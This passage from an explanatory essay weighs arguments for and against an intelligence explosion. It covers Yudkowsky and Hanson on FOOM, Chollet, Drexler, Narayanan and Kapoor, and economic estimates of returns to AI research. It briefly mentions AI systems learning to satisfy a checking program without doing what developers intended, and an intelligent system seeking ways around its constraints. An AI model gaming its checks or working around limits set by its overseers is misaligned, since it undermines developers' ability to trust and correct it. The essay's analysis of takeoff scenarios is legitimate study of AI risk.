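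The nuclear reaction grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Without those, k, the average number of new fissions each fission caused, was 0.9946, too low for the reaction to sustain itself. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the same return per round can produce very different speeds, depending on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky expected an AI system to improve quickly, because it could rewrite its own software or acquire more existing computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

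With k below 1, Yudkowsky expected an "intelligence fizzle", in which even millions of copies of a great mathematician would achieve only slightly more than a single copy. With k just above 1, he expected "intelligence combustion", in which AI would gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy and no single system would contribute more than a small part of the progress. An intelligence explosion requires both a k well above 1 and short rounds. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would take his reactor past 1. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody understood thinking well enough for a similar calculation, and he left the value of k for intelligence as an open problem.

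### Mathematics as a preview

Recent arguments rely more on what AI systems have already done. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, argues mainly from their progress in mathematics. He writes that early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

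Patel writes that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 it could barely solve any problem from a high-school competition, and in 2025 it could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, AI systems began solving problems that mathematicians had not solved. Patel says an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution.

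The general trend has support beyond that one result. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at their main international congress in July 2026 and describes AI's same jump from struggling with arithmetic to settling open questions. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. Many of the others were more relaxed. A fair number had found AI to be of only limited help in their own research, and they seemed to expect it to keep complementing human talent.

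Patel thinks AI research will go the same way because its results can also be checked. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes him as writing that wherever AI systems could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, they went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. An AI researcher can likewise train a model with a proposed change and measure whether it does better. But testing a training method takes chips and time, whereas a computer can often verify a formal proof quickly.

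He also writes that AI systems already work at about ten times human speed and would work nights and weekends, so each automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person. The arithmetic is about right. A week has 168 hours and a normal working week about 40, so working nonstop at ten times the speed comes to 42 times the work. However, this applies only to thinking and writing code, because automating the researcher doesn't make experiments run faster.

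Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts that progress has favoured the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check, but replies that the systems got this far without these abilities and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI company mainly wants to know which recipe trains a better model, and it can profit from one that nobody understands. Trying thousands of ideas and combining results from neighbouring fields would therefore help AI research more than mathematics.

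His example is the transformer, the network design that researchers introduced in 2017 and that today's language models use. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, believes that people could have invented it two years earlier, because several researchers had already recognised the value of its central technique. A tireless reader of research papers might have combined the necessary techniques sooner. But the right techniques are far easier to identify in hindsight. In 2015 they were among many others that came to nothing, and an AI system would have had to test a lot of those as well.

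Eleven days later, Patel (2026) replied to some of his readers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader, who used AI at work every day, said he saw nothing like what the essay described. Patel agreed that AI systems are still worse than humans at almost everything, and said he had long argued this. But he claims they need to excel only at AI research, a narrow field with plenty of checkable results, and that this research would then produce systems with broader abilities. He imagines as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and GPT-6. This answers the objection, since being poor at office work doesn't rule out being good at research, but the argument depends heavily on whether AI research really is so checkable.

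Another reader, Cindy Wu, disputed that point. She argued that someone must first find a score worth improving, and that turning vague goals into measurements a system cannot cheat is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answered that good measurements exist. One is how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which the main stage of training already improves. He also suggested testing how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a system trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that methods developed on narrow tests have often proved useful elsewhere. For example, researchers designed the transformer to improve machine translation, but it was later used to generate images.

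Some of these measurements would be more useful than others. Predicting unseen text gives a finely graded score, so a researcher can detect a small improvement. Passing the relativity test would be impressive, but until some system came close, the test would give almost no guidance about which of two methods was better. Wu's worry about cheating also still applies to the tasks that developers train a model on later, because a system can learn to satisfy the checking program without doing what its developers wanted.

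She also thought Patel had overlooked where the data comes from. He cited a study he had paid for, in which Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared collections of training text and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. Patel counts this as ordinary AI research that AI systems could take over. The study covers only data that developers have released and only the first stage of training, so it can't show how much the companies still need human experts in later stages.

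### Where the argument can fail

Chan and colleagues list four "frictions" that work against the feedback loop. Any of them could make Good's fifth step fail, either because each generation would gain less or because it would take longer. But the frictions are not necessarily fixed. Yudkowsky remarks that an intelligent system would look for ways around whatever was holding it back, unlike a heap of uranium bricks, which does not try to push the control rod back out.

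The first friction is diminishing returns. Easy discoveries run out, and additional researchers may repeat one another's work or be unable to divide a problem between them. A growing workforce may only keep progress steady, as it did in the chip industry, so the workforce estimates don't settle whether progress would speed up. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that AI research could still accelerate once AI systems did all of it, if its returns to research effort stayed at the level they think most likely.

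Research also needs compute for experiments and data for training, and a shortage of either could slow progress no matter how many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace. Training on problems with checkable answers can partly make up for the shortage of text. This works well in mathematics, programming and perhaps AI research, but in biology, checking an answer may require slow and expensive laboratory work.

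Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and the speed of the people doing them would then limit the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks these would be or how much they would slow progress.

The fourth friction is that some processes take a long time no matter how many researchers there are. The main one is training, which can now take three months or more for a large model. If every generation needed a training run that long, there could be at most four generations a year. That limit alone would not prevent an explosion, since ability that doubled with each generation would still grow 16-fold in a year. Developers can also improve a finished model with repeated, shorter rounds of training, although Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far this can go.

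## The view that progress stays incremental

Defenders of the incremental view list obstacles to an intelligence explosion, but they also offer their own accounts of where new abilities come from. If those accounts are right, an AI system that designs a better one would make little progress by itself, even with plenty of chips.

### Many small inventions by many people

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the subject with Yudkowsky on a blog. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him explaining this as a local jump in capability, over weeks or hours, that would leave one system far ahead of everything else. Hanson expected something closer to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view as various people improving various technologies over decades or centuries,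 with each technology giving others a starting point, as gears did for the steam engine and the steam engine did for railways.

Hanson thought that most progress comes from many small improvements, and that each team makes only a tiny share of the ones it relies on. A firm that builds engines needs better steel, better tools and better-trained workers from elsewhere. Its own inventions also leak out when rivals buy its products, hire its staff or copy its methods. A team with a head start therefore tends to advance along with everyone else. In "Dreams of Autarky", a chapter in the debate book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, he objected to the habit of imagining small, self-sufficient units in the future, because real economies have come to depend more and more on trade.

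How far an AI project can pull ahead of its rivals depends on how much of its improvement it produces itself. Suppose inventions from the wider economy improve every AI project by 20% a year, and one project adds a further 5% that it keeps secret. After five years it is 28% ahead, which is a good position for a company but not a takeover. If its secret improvements add 50% a year, it is 7.6 times ahead. Hanson expected AI projects to look like the first case, and Yudkowsky expected something more extreme than the second.

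Both men applied their views to the work of Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose team developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its own tools to build better tools, so that its abilities would compound. Hanson pointed out that the team never got ahead of the rest of the world, and that other groups took up its ideas. Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that the tools helped with only a small part of the work, because the engineers still thought with the same brains.

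Yudkowsky gave a second reply in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, once won a single game against thousands of people who coordinated through an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concluded that people combine their thinking badly because speech is slow, so a machine would not need the processing power of a thousand brains to beat a thousand people. But Kasparov had also studied openings and games that generations of other players had worked out. The match shows that one mind can beat a crowd after learning what the crowd knows, which is only part of what Yudkowsky's argument requires.

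The AI industry that has developed since then doesn't fit either prediction very well. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, sees two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly that has the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Progress is far more concentrated than if it were spread over a whole economy, but no single laboratory has left all the others behind. Lambert expects a year or more of rapid progress and accepts that AI systems are helping to improve AI, but he doesn't think this leads to a fast takeoff.

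Even if Hanson is right, his argument is mostly about who gets ahead. Thousands of firms could trade improvements and speed up together, so the whole economy could accelerate without any one firm pulling ahead.

### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a world of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. He called the collection "comprehensive AI services". It would be general because developers could produce a new service for any new task, and no single system would have to do everything.

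In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, Drexler (2019) argued that AI systems come from research and development, which is "a bunch of tasks to automate". As AI systems take over more of those tasks, AI technology improves faster and supplies better systems for the next round. This feedback loop is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but it doesn't resemble Good's machine, because no system rewrites itself or pursues a plan to become smarter. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler said that agents are products of the technology and not its centre.

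Drexler's picture is incremental only in how tasks get automated. The abstract of *Reframing superintelligence* describes "incremental yet potentially thorough automation of human tasks", and in the 2018 talk he called AI services the short path to superintelligence. If the automation became thorough, human work would no longer limit the speed of AI development. The loop could then accelerate without any self-improving machine, so the view gives little reason to expect progress to stay slow.

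AI has also become less divided than Drexler imagined. Developers now sell general models that write code, translate and analyse data, rather than a separate service for each task. They still run many copies of these models with different tools and instructions, and improving the models still takes a whole company's research. So far, Drexler has been more accurate about where the improvement comes from than about what the products would look like.

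### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a popular library for neural networks, went further than Hanson. In a 2017 essay, "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", he argued that improving a system's brain alone can't raise its intelligence very far, because intelligence also depends on the system's body, upbringing, culture and the problems it faces. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. A gifted person 10,000 years ago had fewer than 5,000 words, no writing and little to learn from, and so could do little.

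He concluded that most human problem-solving ability is in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. A whole civilisation created AI, and no individual could have done it. He therefore expected that a future AI system could not build something greater than itself, "no more than any of us can". Like people, it would contribute to a civilisation that builds better AI.

MIRI published Yudkowsky's claim-by-claim reply to the essay. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that general intelligence doesn't exist. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that this average includes worlds without patterns, unlike the one people live in.

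His example was Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule estimates the chance of heads on the next toss as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151/227, or about two-thirds. Someone who already knew that a coin lands heads 73% of the time would predict better for the first few tosses, but the rule does nearly as well within a couple of hundred. It works equally well for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, so it is more general than a fixed guess. A person is more general still, because a person would also notice a coin that strictly alternates. This answers the theorem, but it doesn't show how much more general than a person a machine could be.

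Chollet also argued that if intelligence were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power, and mostly they don't. Yudkowsky replied that humans differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets either, he argued, but that doesn't mean humans can't. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself and within three days was far better than any human, although human players had built up their knowledge over a very long time.

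AlphaGo Zero is a good counterexample to the claim that machines need human culture to surpass humans. It is less useful for judging AI research, because Go has exact rules, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and every game ends with a clear winner. The comparison with chimpanzees is more useful. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned human science, so brains matter a great deal, whatever the surroundings.

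Today's AI systems also start in much richer surroundings than Chollet's gifted ancestor. Developers train them on a large part of what people have written and connect them to computers and the internet. If most human ability is in books and tools, a system that can use nearly all of them already has most of that ability.

Chollet also made an argument that does not depend on what intelligence is. He wrote that civilisation already improves itself, yet has produced only linear progress. In his judgement, physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, although the number of physicists and the money they spent had grown enormously. He expected that better artificial brains would not change this, just as earlier aids to thinking had not. Vinding similarly argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that engineers already need computer programs to design machines, and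 that these programs have brought continued growth but no abrupt explosion.

Yudkowsky largely agreed that recent science looks linear, but blamed human bureaucracies, which he didn't expect to hold back a single unified machine. He also said that world output plainly refutes Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. Both can be right about the record, because they are measuring different things. If engineers make ten useful discoveries every year and each raises output by 1%, the total number of discoveries grows linearly while output grows exponentially, by about 10% a year. Neither series shows what would happen if the number of scientists stopped growing, since it grew throughout both.

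Chollet's most vulnerable claim is that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who had to use ordinary computers. He thought progress would surely speed up, though he guessed it might be only 50 times faster because the researchers' experiments would hold them back. Other people would choose a much lower number than 50, but Chollet's claim requires a number close to 1.

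Chollet's more recent work is about measuring intelligence. In 2025 The Decoder reported that he compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. He designed the ARC series of tests to measure intelligence in this sense, and leading models at that time scored between 0% and 2% on the newest version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported a best score of 0.5% on the next version at its release in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), then 62.7% on its standard setup in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). AI systems can evidently learn to handle unfamiliar puzzles quickly. But the scores don't settle Chollet's earlier point about science, because a computer can supply everything such a puzzle requires. In science, instruments, funding and other people's work can all cause delays.

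### The slow steps after invention

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most of the delay occurs outside the laboratory. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

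They separate several steps that forecasts often merge. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. Each step has its own speed limit, so a model can improve every few months while hospitals and law firms take many years to change.

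Electricity is their main historical case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that factory owners first tried replacing the steam engine with electric power and leaving the rest of the factory unchanged, which brought little benefit. The gains came after about 40 years, when owners understood that they could send power wherever they wanted it and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and dismissed workers.

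Early figures for AI show a similar gap between trying a technology and depending on it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide version of the essay, Narayanan noted that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those numbers are from 2024, and use has grown since, so they are better evidence of how adoption began than of how fast it has moved since.

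This is a persuasive account of why AI might transform the economy slowly. It is a weaker argument against a feedback loop inside an AI company, because the company can use a better model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. The company needs some outside adoption, since sales pay for chips, but it could make a lot of progress before the rest of the economy reorganised. The blogger oliviahelens also objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

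Narayanan seems to have made room for this possibility. The 2025 essay rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios outright. According to the 2026 lecture, the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that prospect seriously but isn't especially worried about it, and he argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. That seems right, but his forecast assumes that recursive self-improvement won't break the pattern, so it can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

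Narayanan makes his more direct argument in a September 2026 note about an Anthropic chart, which showed AI systems leading a growing share of the company's research tasks. He warned against inferring too quickly that delegating tasks leads to automating them, then to automating a whole process, and then to faster progress, recursive self-improvement and finally an explosion. Each step can fail. At many software companies, AI now writes nearly all the code, but the companies still need engineers. They release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much better off their customers are.

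He expects research to go the same way. People can give an AI system any work they understand well enough to specify as a task. They will still have to do the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to describe, and this will limit how fast research moves. He also worries that researchers who all consult similar models will come to have similar ideas, so that each produces more while the field moves more slowly. He admits it is probably too early to tell whether this will hurt the AI companies.

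The software companies are a useful precedent because many people expected a dramatic change there that didn't happen. But customers have to want new software, learn it and trust it, whereas an AI laboratory can often measure within days whether a new training method works. Narayanan makes an exception for a fully closed loop, in which humans contribute nothing between the tasks, and he thinks governments should consider regulating such loops. His argument therefore depends as much as the argument for an explosion on whether AI systems can take over the work humans still do between tasks.

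### What two centuries of steady growth can show

The economic record gives all these arguments some support. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. Americans adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet in that time, and none of these changed the long-run trend very much. Someone who knew only this record would expect AI to be one more invention that keeps growth going at about the usual rate.

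Over a longer period the record is much less smooth. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output going back two million years and found a few long periods of fairly steady growth, separated by abrupt changes. By his rough estimates, the hunter-gatherer economy doubled every 250,000 years, the farming economy doubled every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Each change was a one-time increase in the growth rate, by a factor of roughly 60 to 300. Another increase of that size would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months.

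Hanson said that the pattern only weakly suggests such a jump, because two earlier transitions are very little evidence. He thinks machines that can do human work could cause the next transition, and he has paid particular attention to software copies of human brains. The best-known critic of the runaway machine idea therefore takes seriously a very large break in the pace of growth, but he expects many firms and places to share in it.

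Michael Kremer, an economist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on poverty, offered a reason for the earlier accelerations in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In the simplest version of his model, every person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and technology improves twice as fast. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food meant more people. The growth rate of the population should therefore be proportional to its size, or

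dp/dt = c × p²,

where p is the population, t is time and c is a constant.

If a population of 100 million grows by 0.1% a year, the equation implies that a population of one billion would grow by 1% a year. Starting from 100 million, the first doubling takes 500 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the model has a finite-time singularity after 1,000 years. Kremer found that population estimates from a million years ago until well into the twentieth century fit fairly well with the basic prediction that larger populations grow faster.

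He also looked at regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more inventions, the largest region should have advanced furthest by about 1500, when Europeans began to reconnect them. As he expected, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then mainland Australia and then Tasmania. However, this is only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

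The ancient population figures are mostly educated guesses, and Hanson's separate periods of steady growth fit the same history about as well as Kremer's continuous acceleration. Both accounts still count against the idea that technological progress has always been smooth. Population growth also stopped accelerating. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of estimates and found that it would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. Later in the 1960s, population growth peaked at about 2% a year, and it has since fallen below 1%. As people grew richer they began to have fewer children, so better technology no longer led to faster growth in the number of inventors.

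Progress may have been smooth over the last two centuries because of the nature of technology itself. If every major invention takes decades to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the effects of many inventions overlap and average out. But progress may also have been smooth because the number of researchers has grown by only a few per cent a year. If progress depends on that number, it could not have jumped, whatever the technology. The historical record can't separate the two explanations, because the number of researchers in the whole economy has never increased a hundredfold within a few years.

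Individual projects have come a little closer to a test. The Manhattan Project went from Fermi's first reactor to the first atomic bomb in under three years, with more than 100,000 people working on it. More effort can clearly produce a result sooner. But the project took its scientists from other work and depended on constant government funding, so we can't tell from it what would happen if every field grew that fast or if the results themselves supplied more scientists.

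Machine researchers would restore the link that broke in Kremer's model. A company could spend the proceeds of better technology on chips, run more AI researchers on them and so improve the technology faster, without waiting for new human researchers to be born and raised. Two centuries of steady growth with human researchers are therefore weak evidence about how fast machines would make progress. But the restored link doesn't show that progress would accelerate, because Kremer's simplest model assumes that a person has the same chance of achieving the next 1% improvement however many improvements others have already made.

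## Diminishing returns to research

Economists can check Kremer's assumption by comparing how fast a technology improved with how many people were working on it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison for computer chips, crops, medicines, individual firms and the whole American economy. In almost every case, research effort rose steeply while growth stayed level or slowed.

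A growing workforce of AI systems would speed up progress only if it grew fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the ideas.

### What steady growth has cost

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If 1,000 people improve a product by 5% a year, and thirty years later it takes 2,000 to improve it at the same rate, research productivity has halved. For the economy as a whole, they estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of a highly educated worker. If such a worker earns $100,000, $20 billion of spending counts as 200,000 researchers. This method includes spending on equipment without counting higher salaries as more research.

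Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" examines corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. Average yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research effort rose between threefold and more than 25-fold, depending on the crop and on which research is counted. Research productivity fell by about 4 to 6% a year.

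Medicine has no single measure of output, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses several. It compares spending on newly approved drugs with life expectancy, and falling death rates from particular diseases with the number of research publications and clinical trials. For cancer and heart disease, research productivity fell about as fast as it did for crops. In some areas of medicine, though, ideas seem to have become easier to find for a while before they became harder. A young field such as language-model research could go through a similar period, so a few good years would not show that it had escaped diminishing returns.

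In a larger but less reliable dataset, research productivity fell at more than 85% of firms, by about 10% a year on average.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the American economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Research effort rose 23-fold, while growth not explained by extra labour and capital slowed somewhat. New technologies could in principle keep research productivity steady across the economy even as it falls in each industry, because each one brings a new set of easy improvements, as electric power did after steam. New technologies did appear throughout the period, but not fast enough to prevent the decline.

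Some economists dispute what causes diminishing returns to research. Teresa Fort and four colleagues studied more than four decades of data on American firms' research, patents and growth. According to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from EIG, a policy research group in Washington, their results call into question whether ideas are getting harder to find. Firms might be finding as many ideas as before but getting less growth from them. That would matter a great deal for the wider economy, because AI researchers could produce many ideas that firms fail to turn into growth. It would matter less inside an AI company, which can measure directly whether a new training method needs fewer chips.

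The data themselves are less disputed. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an evidence review for the OECD, Clancy found considerable consensus that constant research effort does not bring constant growth, though he adds that this holds when progress is measured "in a particular way".

### When a growing workforce outpaces harder ideas

Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, had published an equation in 1995 that accounts for this pattern. Applied to AI, it is

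dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β),

where A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many improvements. λ is usually less than 1 because some researchers test the same ideas or have to wait for one another's results. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

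The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β).

If the number of researchers stays the same and β is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises. With β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 24%. To keep growth steady, L has to rise fast enough to make up for this, as it did in the chip industry.

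Now suppose AI systems take over all the research. The number of researchers is then no longer a matter of hiring. It depends on how much compute the company gives them and on how efficiently they use it, so L can be replaced by C × A, where C is compute. The growth rate becomes

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

With C fixed, the exponent λ − β determines whether the growth rate rises or falls. If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate, because the extra workers more than make up for new ideas being harder to find. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research effort, r, and progress speeds up only if r is above 1.

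The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Doubling the effort raises the growth rate at first, but the work gets harder as efficiency improves, and by the time growth has fallen back to its old rate, efficiency has doubled λ/β times. If r is 1.5, doubling the workforce leads to 1.5 doublings of efficiency, which increase the workforce by another 1.5 doublings, so each round produces more doublings than the last, whereas if r is 0.75, each round produces fewer.

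The table shows ten doublings of efficiency, a total increase of about 1,000-fold, assuming that λ = 0.6, compute is fixed, and the first doubling takes six months.

| β | r = λ/β | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 4 times as high | 35 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | Unchanged | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | A quarter as high | 121 months |

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If nothing else intervened, infinitely many doublings would fit into 46 months, which is a finite-time singularity. With r = 0.75, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Efficiency would still grow without limit, and its thousandfold gain in ten years would be remarkable by most standards.

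How fast progress speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β, which r alone doesn't determine. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, r would again be 1.5, but ten doublings would only double the growth rate. Papers also define r differently. Ord defines it as the whole exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. His r would be 1.2 in the first row of the table, though both versions pass 1 at the same point.

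Ord also notes that this is strictly a model of a labour explosion, in which AI systems become cheaper to run and so more numerous, but not necessarily smarter. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because a company could also direct some of its research towards making the systems more intelligent, and would presumably choose the better mixture. That is reasonable about the workforce, but it doesn't make the whole model cautious, because the equation leaves out other things that could slow the research, such as a shortage of compute for experiments.

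### Thorstad's objection

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), David Thorstad used the findings on research productivity against the arguments of Good and Chalmers. He disputed the claim that self-improving AI systems would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argued that a claim this strong needs strong evidence, and he thought its defenders had not supplied it.

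Thorstad's reasons for doubt included physical limits on hardware and the chance that one slow part of the process would hold back the rest. He also argued that ideas get harder to find, which bears directly on the fifth step of Good's argument. If each improvement is harder than the last, a machine has to become better at research just to keep improving at the same rate. Chalmers's proportionality thesis assumes that its research ability would grow fast enough, but Thorstad saw no reason to accept this, given how steeply research productivity has fallen in the fields economists have studied.

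Falling research productivity is a good answer to anyone who finds the thesis obvious, but it doesn't settle whether r is above 1, because productivity falls sharply in both the accelerating and slowing cases in the table. In the accelerating case, the workforce grows about 1,000-fold while the growth rate only quadruples, so research productivity falls by a factor of 256. In the slowing case, it falls by a factor of 4,096.

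The historical cases show the same thing. When growth is roughly steady, r roughly equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Chip density doubled more than 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r was about 5. Crop yields doubled once while research effort doubled between 1.6 and 4.6 times, so r was about 0.2 to 0.6. Yet research productivity fell at similar rates in the two fields. Chip research needed so many more people partly because chips improved so much, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that the field's rapid expansion may explain why its productivity fell so fast.

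An r of 5 did not set off an explosion in chips because the feedback was missing. Denser chips helped engineers but didn't double their number every two years, and additional engineers still had to be paid and trained. The estimate is also on the high side because it counts equipment spending as research effort. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when the number of researchers grows but their other resources don't. This is the relevant case for AI systems working with a fixed stock of chips.

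Thorstad could fairly answer that showing how r might be above 1 doesn't show that it is. Those who predict an explosion still have to measure r, and they also need it to stay above 1. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### Estimates for AI research

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho developed a method for estimating r from patchy data, and most later estimates build on it. Researchers have a year-by-year record of how well computer chess programs play, but for most of AI they have only an average rate of progress over a long period, which many combinations of λ and β could explain. The method starts with a wide range of possible values, gives more weight to those that fit the data, and produces a range rather than a single estimate.

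Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied it to computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, using a public database. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability are wide. For language models, the range is about 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above 1. The other two, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include values both above and below 1.

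Paper counts are a crude measure of research effort. A count of papers on language, for example, leaves out the computer vision research that contributed much to residual connections, a technique language models use. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's records for 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency in the field roughly tripled. They gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, matching its share of the research budget. These figures give an r of about 0.96.

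So the estimate for language models falls from almost 2 to just under 1 when the measure of effort changes. OpenAI's figures have a flaw similar to the paper count's, since they leave out academic research that the company learned from. That research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so counting it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r, unless, as Ho and Whitfill also suggest, outside ideas help the leading companies little because nobody has tested them on very large models.

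The other half of the calculation, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates of it. The next table shows what each would imply for r if research effort tripled every year, which is roughly what they assume.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main stage of training, small models | 0.4 |
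| 2.5-fold | Main stage of training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Main stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, and so an r of 1, in their own rough calculation of whether AI progress already sustains itself. The smallest number in the table has little bearing on the leading companies, which train large models. Even without it, r could be from 0.8 to 2.1, depending on whose measurement of progress is right.

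Chan and colleagues give reasons why the published estimates of r could be too high or too low. Companies increased their compute very quickly during the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to better methods may have come from the extra compute, or may have been possible only because of it. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in little runs. If so, r would be lower than the estimates suggest when compute is fixed. The estimates could also be too low, because most cover only the main stage of training and ignore improvements in later training or in the tools a model uses.

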